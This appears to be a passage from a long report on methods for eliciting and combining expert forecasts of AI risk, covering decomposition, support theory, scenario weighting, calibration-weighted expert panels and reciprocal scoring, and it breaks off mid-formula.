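None of this makes the forecasts more accurate, and it takes a lot of time. If the median hours were typical, the 22 participants spent about 1,200 hours between them, compared with roughly 700 hours for all 2,778 people who answered ESPAI in 2023. Whether the result is worth that time depends on the decision. A government considering whether to pay for tests of dangerous AI abilities could learn from the project that a positive result would alarm even the sceptics, but one deciding how much to spend on preventing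 a catastrophe this century would still have to choose between two risk estimates that differ by a factor of about 170.

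## Breaking a question into parts

In the 2023 project, the sceptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for AI to wipe out humanity, and the concerned group argued that many unlikely things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Both groups were using decomposition, which replaces one hard judgment with several smaller ones and a rule for combining them. Engineers have long done this. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a landmark 1975 study of reactor safety that split a catastrophic failure into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined them. People who study AI risk mostly have to ask experts for such probabilities, whereas reactor engineers have records of how often valves and pumps fail.

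### Chains, scenarios and factors

Some events happen only if every step in a series succeeds. A burglar has to find the house, get past the lock and leave unseen. For a chain of steps $s_1$ to $s_n$,

$$P(E) = P(s_1)\times P(s_2\mid s_1)\times\dots\times P(s_n\mid s_1,\dots,s_{n-1}).$$

The vertical bar means "given that", so each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded.

Other events depend on which of several futures comes about. If the scenarios $S_j$ do not overlap and together cover every possibility, then

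$$P(E) = \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(E\mid S_j).$$

Someone might think that rapid AI progress is 20% likely, and that a catastrophe is 10% likely with it and 1% likely without it. Their overall probability of a catastrophe should then be 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1%, or 2.8%.

A forecaster can also build a quantity from factors, usually by multiplying them:

$$Q = f_1\times f_2\times\dots\times f_n.$$

The yearly loss from ransomware, for example, is the number of criminal groups, times the number of attacks each attempts in a year, times the share that succeed, times the average damage per successful attack. The share that succeed may itself depend on a chain of steps.

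### How the form pushes the answer

Multiplying the probabilities of several steps turns modest differences into large ones. If one expert gives each of five steps 60% and another gives each 80%, their overall estimates are 7.8% and 32.8%, a fourfold difference. Yet few people could justify choosing 60% over 80% for something like the chance that a company deploys an unsafe system. Splitting a question into more steps also lowers the product, unless the forecaster gives the smaller steps higher probabilities.

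In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50% for each stage, his chance came to about 2%. Trump won the nomination. That doesn't prove 2% was wrong, but multiplying a chain of probabilities this way has a general weakness. A candidate who survives three stages is probably stronger than he first looked, so his chance at the fourth should be higher.

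An extreme case shows how much this dependence can matter. Suppose that 60% of criminal groups are skilled enough to pass all five steps of an attack and the other 40% would fail at every one. Each step then has a 60% success rate. Multiplying the five rates gives 7.8%, but the chance of completing the attack is 60%. The correct probabilities to multiply are 60% for the first step and 100% for each later step, because any group that passes the first step will pass the rest.

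Listing alternative routes pushes the answer up instead. If any one of $m$ independent routes leads to the event, and route $j$ works with probability $p_j$, then

$$P(E) = 1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-p_j).$$

Five independent routes to an AI catastrophe, each with a 10% chance, give a combined risk of 41%. An analyst can therefore influence the result by choosing what to list. Listing five things that must all happen before a catastrophe, and giving each an 80% chance, produces a risk of 32.8%. If the analyst instead lists five safeguards that must all hold, also at 80% each, the chance of safety is 32.8% and the risk is 67.2%.

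### Support theory

The sums so far assume that people's probabilities stay the same however the analyst divides the event. They don't. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory in 1994 to explain why. On their account, people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves, by how much evidence each description brings to mind. If $s(A)$ is the support for description $A$ and $s(B)$ the support for its alternative, the judged probability of $A$ is

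$$P(A,B)=\frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}.$$

Unpacking $A$ into $A_1$ and $A_2$ usually increases its support, because people think of cases they had overlooked or take them more seriously:

$$s(A)\le s(A_1)+s(A_2).$$

Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58%. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, separate judgments raised the total from 32% to 53%. The true figures were about 92% and 8%, so judging causes separately made the total for natural causes more accurate and the total for unnatural causes less accurate.

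Experts do this too. Donald Redelmeier and colleagues (1995) described a patient with a heart attack to 52 physicians and asked each physician for the probability of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to surviving more than ten years. The outcomes covered every possibility without overlapping, yet the average answers added up to 164%. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reported the same kind of inflation when specialists spelled out possible futures for Canada and Japan.

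People also tend to neglect whatever the list leaves out. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, with a branch for "all other problems". When the researchers removed several major branches, participants should have moved all of those branches' probability to "other", but they moved far too little. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake.

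Unpacking doesn't always raise an estimate. Steven Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that listing unusual examples can lower it. A death from disease seemed less likely when the description mentioned pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis, presumably because people thought about those instead of cancer and heart disease. When an event requires every part to happen, thinking about the parts also draws attention to obstacles. This may be why ESPAI respondents gave such late dates for full automation of labor after forecasting individual jobs.

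### When decomposition should help

Decomposition is most useful when people know more about the parts than about the whole. Few people know how much petrol a country burns in a year, but many can estimate the number of cars and how far each one goes. But a part can be easier to picture without being better known. Ransomware gangs rarely publish their failures, so the success rate at each stage of an attack may be less well known than the yearly losses. In their paper on the methodology of AI risk models, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts can often judge a broad step from what they know of its outcomes, whereas breaking it down forces them to name specific pathways, and they miss others.

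The errors should also be unrelated, so that some cancel. Suppose an expert estimates four factors and is typically off by a factor of two on each. The product is typically off by a factor of $2^{\sqrt4}=4$ if the errors are unrelated, but by $2^4=16$ if all four estimates are too high or too low together. A direct guess that is usually within a factor of three would be better than either. One person's errors are unlikely to be unrelated, since someone who overrates AI will probably overrate its effect on every factor. Giving the parts to different experts reduces this problem, but each may imagine a different attack, and the combined estimate may not match any attack that could actually happen.

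Finally, the analyst has to say how the parts depend on each other, which can be a lot of work. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five parameters has ten pairs that could be correlated, and a model with ten has 45. In most current AI risk models, the parts are assumed to be independent, an assumption that Jackson and colleagues call "rarely justified".

### The record on accuracy

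J. Scott Armstrong, William Denniston and Matt Gordon reported in 1975 that people estimated obscure quantities more accurately when they broke the question into parts, especially when they knew little about the answer. In *Judgmental Decomposition: When Does It Work?* (1994), Donald MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed two earlier studies and found that decomposition helped on nine problems with extreme and uncertain answers, such as very large numbers, but not on six that were more ordinary. In their own experiments, with 280 people and ten problems, decomposition again helped with the extreme quantities but often made estimates of the others less accurate. In a 2001 review, MacGregor recommended decomposition mainly for highly uncertain quantities and warned that multiplication is especially sensitive to errors in the same direction.

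If a direct guess could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, multiplying estimates of the question's parts is a great improvement even when the product is off by a factor of four. But when the direct guess is already within 30%, the errors in four separate estimates will probably make the answer worse.

Some studies found no benefit from decomposition. When Max Henrion, Gregory Fischer and Theresa Mullin (1993) asked people for ranges as well as best guesses, decomposition improved neither accuracy nor calibration. Magne Jørgensen (2004) studied seven teams that estimated the work for software projects, either as a whole or by adding up estimates for each task. The whole-project estimates seemed accurate only when the team remembered a very similar project. He concluded that teams that remembered no such project should add up task estimates.

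Unpacking can also help by offsetting a known bias. People usually underestimate how long a task will take, and Justin Kruger and Matt Evans (2004) found that listing the subtasks lengthened people's estimates. For AI catastrophe, nobody knows whether people's first answers are too high or too low, so it is unclear whether raising or lowering them would help.

### Fifty estimates from each expert

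*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious use of decomposition for AI risk so far. It models nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each model calculates the expected yearly damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. It breaks the chance of success down into a chain of steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics.

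Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine models, which covered ransomware attacks on small companies. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The team's earlier malware study asked about a single step, but this model had ten factors. The experts estimated each factor at five levels of AI ability, defined by the hardest task an AI system could solve on a benchmark. The benchmark was either Cybench or BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws that people had reported for rewards. Each expert therefore made 50 estimates, each with a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, a confidence level for that range and written reasons. Following IDEA, the experts went through the estimates twice, with a workshop in between.

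For each step, the experts gave the chance of success assuming the previous step had succeeded. This is enough if success at one step means the attack has also succeeded at every earlier step. Otherwise, the answers can miss dependence on earlier steps.

To combine the answers, Murray and colleagues fitted a curve to each estimate and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for every factor and calculates the total. Each draw takes all its values from the same expert, which preserves the disagreement between experts. Suppose one expert gives 90% for each of five steps and another gives 50%. Multiplying the steps gives 59% for the first expert and 3% for the second, an average of 31%. If the analyst averaged the experts at each step first, every step would be 70% and the overall probability only 17%. Within each expert's answers, though, the simulation draws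 the factors independently, so the range will be too narrow for someone whose guesses all err in the same direction.

The model also leaves out the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although easier attacks would presumably attract more criminals. Suppose two outcomes are equally likely: 100 attacks with a 10% success rate, or 300 attacks with a 30% success rate. Multiplying the average number of attacks (200) by the average success rate (20%) gives 40 successes, but the two outcomes produce 10 and 90 successes, which average 50.

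For the other eight risk models, language models gave the estimates in place of human experts. Both groups estimated the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but some of their quantities were up to 70% lower. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were all 70% lower, the total would be less than 3% of the humans' figure. Two groups can therefore agree on most parts of a risk model and still disagree on the total. In practice, the human experts' estimates of how much AI increases total risk were in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimates.

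Two of the models produced a stranger result, in which the AI systems of late 2025 *reduced* the expected damage. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way, and partly to their ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline without AI. The formula they used for the mean of a quantity shows how this can happen. With lowest value $a$, most likely value $m$ and highest value $b$,

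$$\text{mean}=\frac{a+4m+b}{6}.$$

Suppose the baseline damage is most likely $1 million but could range from $0.5 million to $19.5 million, which gives a mean of $4 million. If an expert says that AI raises the most likely damage to $1.2 million, with a range from $0.8 million to $2 million, the mean falls to about $1.3 million. The expert meant that AI makes attacks worse, but the mean fell because the expert forgot to include rare disasters.

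There has been little validation. One specialist reviewed each baseline. In a small test described in their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. This shows that the reviewer was paying attention, but not that the other nine were right. The methodology also assigns zero probability to an attack succeeding by a route missing from the model, the same kind of omission that misled the mechanics.

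Checking the totals against history is hard because, as Jackson and colleagues note, estimates of the damage from past attacks vary widely. As criminals adopt AI, it will also become harder to observe attacks made without it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes testing such models by giving them data from before a major incident and checking whether they predict it. Until someone does this, Murray and colleagues seem right to advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The models are more useful for showing where experts disagree. In the ransomware model, the experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success at each step.

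### Trees that start from the answer

The Forecasting Research Institute has used decomposition for a different purpose, to find out which events would change people's minds. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They first asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They then asked for events that would shift that estimate, usually along one path with stages at three dates before 2100, and for a new estimate assuming that each event had happened. An interviewee might say, for example, that an AI system locking many citizens out of their bank accounts would raise the risk. The dates were fixed at first, but they didn't suit people who expected rapid progress, so interviewees began to propose their own.

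The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters judged some of these, along with ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by the share of a person's uncertainty that its answer was expected to remove, the same measure the Institute used for its cruxes. Nine of the 13 interview questions in the comparison scored higher than all ten popular ones, and the interview questions that would resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

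This is evidence that interviews produce better questions, but it does not show that they produce better forecasts. The forecasters gave many of their answers in a minute or less, and even the best question removed only about 6% of their uncertainty. The trees also cannot be used to check the original estimates of extinction risk. A tree that follows one path leaves out other ways AI could cause extinction. In addition, the risks shown after each event in the report's summary diagram are not independent estimates, because McCaslin and colleagues calculated them by scaling the experts' average direct answer, 17%, up or down.

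### Risk in slow and rapid worlds

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP, a repeated survey of a fixed panel, uses scenarios. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports on its ninth wave, from May and June 2026. Panellists estimated the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They did so for a slow scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and for a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. They forecast other outcomes in the same way, including cybercrime losses reported to the FBI.

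| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Reported cybercrime losses in 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| Reported cybercrime losses in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Turning these into one overall risk requires a weight for each scenario. In an earlier wave, the Forecasting Research Institute reported average weights of 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for a middle scenario. If the risk in the middle scenario is $x$, the overall risk by 2100 is

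$$0.23\times10\% + 0.28\times2\% + 0.49x.$$

With $x$ between 2% and 10%, the total is between 3.8% and 7.8%. This range is only a rough guide, because the weights come from the LEAP result that the Institute corrected, and they are not probabilities of the scenarios. Combining the panel's averages with its medians is also questionable. Applying each panellist's weights to that person's own risks and then taking the median would be better.

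To compare AI with other causes of catastrophe, the Institute divided each panellist's estimate of the risk from AI by the same panellist's estimate of the risk from any cause. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one.

The table doesn't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk by a factor of five, because panellists may have taken into account other ways a world with rapid progress might differ, such as how fiercely countries compete. The cybercrime forecasts for 2026 suggest something like this, since they are 24% higher in the rapid scenario even though the year was nearly half over and the scenarios describe AI in 2030. Perhaps panellists reasoned that a world headed for rapid progress would already have more capable criminals, or they raised every figure without much thought about the year.

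### When the parts and the whole disagree

This evidence doesn't show whether experts' estimates of the parts, once combined, agree with their own direct answers. Murray and colleagues compared the human experts' total with the simulated experts' total, not with a direct estimate from the same nine people. The conditional trees took the direct answer as their starting point. LEAP could test this by asking each panellist for the scenario weights, the risk within each scenario and the overall risk, ideally with half the panel answering the overall question first.

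If the direct answer differs from the product of the steps, the arithmetic doesn't show which to change. Suppose an expert gives 60% for each of five steps but 25% for the whole. The steps multiply to only 7.8%, but raising each to about 76% would give 25%. An expert who can't say whether a typical step is 60% or 76% likely has no reason to abandon the direct answer. If the expert had forgotten a step that rests on good data, the direct answer should change.

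The experiments suggest relying on an estimate built from parts when the total is very large or unfamiliar and there is evidence about each part, and on a direct estimate when the expert remembers similar cases. For ransomware, this favours using records of past losses to estimate the current total, and a breakdown into steps to work out where AI might add to it. AI catastrophe meets neither condition, since it has no precedent and the estimates of its parts are mostly guesses too. Averaging the two estimates is then more defensible than choosing one, for the same reason that averaging a person's first and second guesses helped in Herzog and Hertwig's experiment.

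It would also be worth asking the same person about both chains, the steps that lead to catastrophe and the safeguards that prevent it. The two results should add up to 100%. Someone who gave 80% for every item in both lists of five would get 32.8% for each outcome, leaving about a third of the probability unaccounted for.

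## Testing and weighting experts by calibration

An organiser can use arithmetic to check whether an expert's answers contradict each other, but needs questions with known answers to judge which of two consistent experts to believe. Such questions can be used for training, selection or weighting. Training gives people practice, so that they learn how far to trust their own judgment. Selection admits only people who have done well before. Weighting gives better performers more influence over the panel's answer. Selection and weighting work only if some people are reliably better than others, but training can work even if everyone is equally skilled.

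### Practice with feedback

In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had participants answer 200 questions per session and say how sure they were of each answer. After each session, participants saw how often they had been right at each level of confidence. Their calibration improved considerably over eleven sessions, but almost all the improvement followed the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to some related tasks and not at all to two others.

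The best evidence on forecasting comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began in 2011. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned some of its volunteers to a course of less than an hour. The course taught habits such as looking up how often similar events had happened and averaging several estimates. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016) that over four years, trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 11% better than untrained forecasters', enough to lower a score of 0.20 to 0.18 or 0.19. Because assignment was random, this is good evidence that the training helped modestly, at least on short-range questions about world politics.

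A course of that length would take about four times as long as the ESPAI questionnaire. A few practice questions with immediate feedback might provide much of the benefit, if AI researchers learn as quickly as Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants did. But practice on general-knowledge questions might not improve forecasts of HLMI, because the participants' improvement didn't always carry over to new tasks.

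### Selecting superforecasters

After its first year, the Good Judgment Project also put the top 2% of its forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into small elite teams. If their first-year results had been mostly luck, they should have fallen back towards the average in the second year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters*, by Barbara Mellers and colleagues (2015), reports that they did not fall back in either of the next two years. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2% from one year to the next, compared with the 2% or so expected from luck alone.

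Selection probably doesn't fully explain the superforecasters' later results. They also had able teammates and a title to live up to, and Mellers and colleagues list the better environment among their explanations. The later results therefore show the combined effect of selection and elite teams.

Choosing experts by reputation instead has a poor record. Tetlock's 2005 book found that regional specialists predicted events in their own regions little better than random guessing, according to a summary by IFP, a policy institute. Roger Cooke, who devised the classical model, writes in the magazine Resources that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status. These findings count against filling an AI panel with famous names, but they don't show that knowledge of AI is useless. A superforecaster who has never trained a neural network may know how uncertain to be without knowing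 what is technically possible.

Selecting experts can be seen as an extreme form of weighting. Colson and Cooke (2017) point out in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that choosing the superforecasters gave the other 98% of participants a weight of zero.

### How the classical model scores an expert

Studies that use the classical model typically have about ten test questions. For each one, an expert states three values: a 5% point, which the expert thinks the true value has only a 5% chance of falling below, a 50% point and a 95% point. These divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is perfectly calibrated, the true values should fall into the bins in the proportions

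$$p=(0.05,\ 0.45,\ 0.45,\ 0.05).$$

The analyst then counts the shares $s_1$ to $s_4$ of true values that actually fell into each bin and measures how far they diverge from the expected shares:

$$D(s,p)=\sum_{j=1}^{4}s_j\ln\frac{s_j}{p_j}.$$

An empty bin contributes zero. For a calibrated expert with $n$ independent questions, $2nD$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve for how large such gaps get by chance. The calibration score is the probability that a calibrated expert would do at least as badly:

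$$C=P\bigl(\chi^2_3\ge 2nD(s,p)\bigr).$$

With 20 questions, a perfect match would put 1, 9, 9 and 1 true values in the bins. Suppose the counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2 instead. The outer shares are 0.1 and the inner shares 0.4, so

$$2nD=40\left(0.2\ln\frac{0.1}{0.05}+0.8\ln\frac{0.4}{0.45}\right)\approx1.78.$$

A calibrated expert would do at least this badly 62% of the time, so the score is 0.62. If all four counts are 5, half the true values lie outside ranges that should have contained 90% of them. Then $2nD$ is about 20.4 and the score is 0.00014.

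Most experts do badly on this test. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 49 studies from fields such as volcanology and public health. About three-quarters of the 530 experts scored below 0.05, though only about one in twenty calibrated experts should score that low.

The calibration score can rank people differently from the Brier score. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, imagine two forecasters who each give a chance of rain for 1,000 days, using ten probabilities from 5% to 95% equally often. With the first forecaster, it rains on exactly the stated share of days. With the second, it rains on only 1% of the days given any probability below half, including 45%, and on 99% of the rest. The second is terribly calibrated but has a Brier score of 0.09,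 compared with 0.17 for the first. (Nane and Cooke use a version of the score that doubles both figures.)

They treat this as a fault in the Brier score, but it is a fault only if the reader needs to take the stated probabilities at face value. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would do much better with the second forecaster, who almost always knows which days will be wet.

### From scores to weights

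An expert can protect the calibration score by giving very wide ranges. With counts of 0, 10, 10 and 0 in the example above, the score is still 0.24, although ranges that should miss two true values in 20 have missed none. The model therefore adds an information score, which rises as the ranges narrow. On a uniform scale, if the expert's four bins cover shares $r_1$ to $r_4$ of the range of possible answers, the information in one answer is

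$$I=\sum_{j=1}^{4}p_j\ln\frac{p_j}{r_j}.$$

If possible answers run from 0 to 100, an expert whose three points are 10, 30 and 50 gets 0.58, and one whose points are 10, 20 and 30 gets 1.19. The analyst sets the range by finding the lowest and highest values among the experts' answers and the true value, then adding a margin at each end. An expert's score therefore depends partly on the other experts' answers.

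Cooke (2016) sets out the weights in his *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*. Expert $e$, with calibration score $C_e$ and average information $I_e$, gets a weight proportional to

$$w_e=\begin{cases}C_e\,I_e & \text{if } C_e\ge\alpha\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The panel's answer is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. The analyst tries different cut-offs $\alpha$ and keeps the one that gives this answer the highest product of calibration and information on the test questions. A common variant recalculates the information score for each question, so an expert who knows less about a question can reduce their influence on it by giving a wider range.

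Calibration scores vary much more than information scores, so they largely determine the weights. An expert with a calibration score of 0.62 and an information score of 0.58 gets about 2,000 times the weight of an expert with a calibration score of 0.00014 and an information score of 1.19. In 12 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, the question-by-question weights reproduced the best expert's answers.

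The cut-off makes this concentration worse. Cooke's theory requires a cut-off so that experts do best in the long run by stating what they believe, but it doesn't determine the level. In his *Response to discussants* (2008), Cooke credits the statistician Simon French with the idea of choosing the level that makes the panel perform best. He adds that some practitioners set it low enough to keep every expert, which departs from the theory but has worked well in practice.

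### Weighted answers against a plain average

Analysts use the classical model when they can't obtain the true values, so they can almost never check how well it does on the questions they care about. Researchers instead split the test questions, using one part to set the experts' weights and the rest to score the weighted panel. They compare that score with the score of an average that weights every expert equally.

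Robert Clemen raised the problem in 2008 and tried removing one question at a time. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng repeated his test on more studies, and Justin Eggstaff and colleagues later tried every possible division of the questions.

| Test | Studies | Result for performance weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen, one question removed at a time | 14 | Better in 9, which could be chance |
| Lin and Cheng (2008), same method | 28 | Significantly better |
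| Lin and Cheng (2009), same method | 40 | No significant difference |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, all divisions | 62 | Better in 45 |
| Colson and Cooke, 80% of questions set the weights | 33 | Better in 26 |
| Cooke and colleagues, same method | 49, including those 33 | Better in 42 |

Cooke has a good objection to testing weights by removing one question at a time. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of heads, another says 20%, and the coin lands heads exactly half the time. Weights based on how well each expert fits the record should be equal, so the panel's forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the panel gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Removing a head shifts the weights the other way. The weights therefore always favour the expert who was worse on the removed toss, whereas with a fresh toss this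 would happen only half the time.

The more favourable tests have weaknesses too. Colson and Cooke found that the performance-weighted panel's combined score was typically 3.4 times the equal-weighted panel's on the questions used to set the weights, but only 1.4 times on new ones. Performance weights also scored worse on calibration alone, averaging 0.43 on new questions in the 49 studies, against 0.54 for equal weights. Their combined score was higher because their ranges were narrower. Cooke and colleagues call the loss modest, and a perfectly calibrated expert would average only 0.5. But the model's cut-off is set to maximise the combined score, and someone who mainly fears overconfidence might reasonably prefer equal weights.

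Weighting experts by performance adds little for readers who want a single best number. Cooke and colleagues compared three ways of producing one: averaging the experts' 50% points, taking a plain average of their distributions, and weighting the distributions by performance. Errors from the first method were typically 1.65 times as large as those from the performance-weighted distribution and 1.46 times as large as those from the plain average. Most of the improvement therefore came from averaging whole distributions. Weighting cut the remaining error by only about 11%, apparently on the same questions used to set the weights.

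In one case, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, while both pooled distributions had medians close to the true count of 200. AI Impacts already averages respondents' whole distributions, so ESPAI gets this benefit without test questions.

The small number of test questions also makes the scores and weights less reliable. Nane and Cooke acknowledge that with so few questions the chi-square approximation is poor and can detect only large differences between experts, though they say such differences are usually present. The weights can also depend heavily on which questions are used. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights for every possible set of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and seven of them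 went from none of the weight to all of it depending on which three questions were left out.

Weights also can't correct an error that everyone makes. In Nane and Cooke's data for the same study, all 20 experts' central estimates were too low on two of the 16 questions. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in where the true values fell within the experts' ranges, while differences between experts explained less than 2%.

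Critics have asked whether lasting differences in skill exist. Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argued that weighting experts unequally is unlikely to bring significant benefits because expertise is hard to measure reliably. Cooke (2015) replied that they had ignored extensive public data on experts' performance. Bolger and Rowe answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* (2015) that only experiments could settle the matter.

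Cooke and colleagues have since tested whether the differences are noise. They shuffled the answers within each panel a thousand times, so that each imaginary expert had a random mix of real people's answers. If real experts differed only by chance, about two or three of the 49 real panels should have had an average calibration score above the 95th percentile of their shuffled versions, but 20 did. This is strong evidence that people who do well on some test questions tend to do well on others in the same session. It doesn't establish that the differences last, because a person who was tired all afternoon or misunderstood the 5% point would produce the same pattern.

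Most of the evidence for performance weights comes from Cooke and his collaborators. He has reasons to distrust other people's calculations, since Lin and Cheng's figures often don't match the published ones and six of their 28 studies can't be identified. But Eggstaff's code, which Cooke trusts, also needed some corrections after publication. Performance weights probably help in the fields where analysts have used them, but by less than the original comparisons suggested.

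### Which test questions would resemble AGI?

No published forecast of AI timing or AI risk appears to have used the classical model. Gruetzemacher (2019), in *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI*, calls it "a very powerful technique", but his table of earlier AI forecasts includes no example of its use. Barrett and colleagues' simulated panel used unequal weights, but the weights didn't depend on accuracy.

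Cooke and colleagues suggest finding test questions by describing the target as an experiment that is possible in principle but not in practice, then looking for similar measurements that somebody has made but not published. This could work well for some AI risks. If the target is how much a language model helps criminals write malware, an unpublished trial with human attackers would be a good source of test questions.

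For the arrival of HLMI, each type of question tests only part of the judgment:

- Unpublished benchmark results would test knowledge of current systems, and the analyst could score the answers immediately. They would reveal little about foresight.
- Forecasts of AI performance, spending or adoption a year ahead would test foresight, but only over a small part of the distance to HLMI.
- Questions about how long older technologies took to spread would cover decades. An expert could answer them well by knowing the history of electrification and still be wrong about AI.

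Questions about next year's AI also violate the assumption of independence. If AI advances quickly, it will probably beat expectations on coding, mathematics and sales together. In the extreme case, all ten true values land in the same bin, and even a perfectly calibrated expert can't score above 0.001. That is the score when they land in the bin just above the 50% point, where $2nD$ is $20\ln(1/0.45)$, or 16. Real questions wouldn't move together this closely, but the model would still count one surprising year as ten separate failures. Spreading the questions over several years and subjects would reduce the problem. LEAP could do this more easily than ESPAI because it returns to the same panel.

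Even if an analyst overcame all these problems, the weights would still tend to concentrate on one or two people, and views on AI panels are much further apart than on most panels. If the weights jumped between the sceptics and the concerned participants of the 2023 adversarial collaboration as they did among the ice-sheet experts, a few test questions on another subject could change the panel's risk estimate by a factor of more than a hundred.

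Superforecasters are also selected on questions that differ from the target questions, because they earned the title on short-range ones. Gruetzemacher claims that superforecasting does no better than a coin toss beyond five years. That seems to stretch Tetlock's earlier results, which concerned predictions by experts rather than superforecasters.

In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 over periods of up to 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also declined faster on topics where specialists had no short-range advantage. Forecasting skill can therefore last for decades on some questions. But these variables change slowly, and many people who expect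 HLMI soon believe that AI will change quickly.

### Predicting other forecasters

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed a way to reward forecasts that nobody can check for decades. The method divides skilled forecasters into groups that don't communicate and rewards each person for predicting another group's median. Forecasters who think the other group is skilled and trying hard may predict its median best by giving their own best guess at the truth. In an experiment with questions that resolved, people rewarded this way were about as accurate as people rewarded for matching the outcomes.

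The incentive depends on what forecasters believe about each other. If the penalty for answer $x$ is its squared distance from the other group's median $m$, then

$$E\bigl[(x-m)^2\bigr]=\bigl(x-E[m]\bigr)^2+\mathrm{Var}(m),$$

which is lowest when $x$ equals the median the forecaster expects. The truth doesn't appear in the formula. Someone with good evidence for a 20% risk who expects the others to say 1% should also say 1%. If everyone reasons this way, the group can converge on a conventional answer that few of its members believe. The method therefore rewards shared errors as much as shared knowledge.

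The XPT avoided part of this problem by asking participants for their own forecasts and, separately, for predictions of other people's forecasts. Participants could therefore report an unusual view and still earn the bonus for predicting others' views accurately. The Forecasting Research Institute found that those who predicted others' views best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source, including AI.

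People often assume that others think as they do, which alone could produce this result. Predicting other forecasters well may therefore not be a sign of predicting events well, or a reason to trust the lower estimates. A participant who put extinction from AI at 0.5% and assumed everyone agreed would miss the superforecasters' median of 0.38% by 0.12 percentage points and the AI experts' 3% by 2.5 points. One who put it at 20% and assumed the same would miss by almost 20 and by 17 points. The first participant's predictions would be much more accurate, even without knowing any more about AI or other people.

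Other evidence of forecasting skill may support higher estimates of AI risk. A commenter on the Institute's announcement listed several forecasters and groups with strong results in a public contest, including the team Samotsvety and the site Metaculus, and noted that they give higher AI risks than the average superforecaster. The commenter conceded that the sample was tiny and that members of the same community may share views. The Institute treats skill at predicting others' forecasts as a possible early indicator of long-range accuracy, and plans to compare participants' accuracy on questions that resolve in 2024, 2030 and 2050.

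## Whether panels give steadier answers

Keeping the same people on a panel for years lets researchers compare the members' accuracy. Researchers can also repeat a question to see whether any member gives the same answer as before.

### Three reasons for a different answer

Suppose a researcher says in 2025 that human-level AI will arrive in 2045, and a year later says 2038. New evidence may have changed her mind. She may instead have no firm date in mind and give a somewhat different one each time someone asks. Or the second questionnaire may have worded the question differently. The newer answer reflects what has happened in AI only if the first explanation is right.

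If person $i$ gives answer $y_{it}$ at time $t$, the answer combines a belief $b_{it}$, a random error $e_{it}$ and the effect of the wording, $f_t$. The change between two surveys is then

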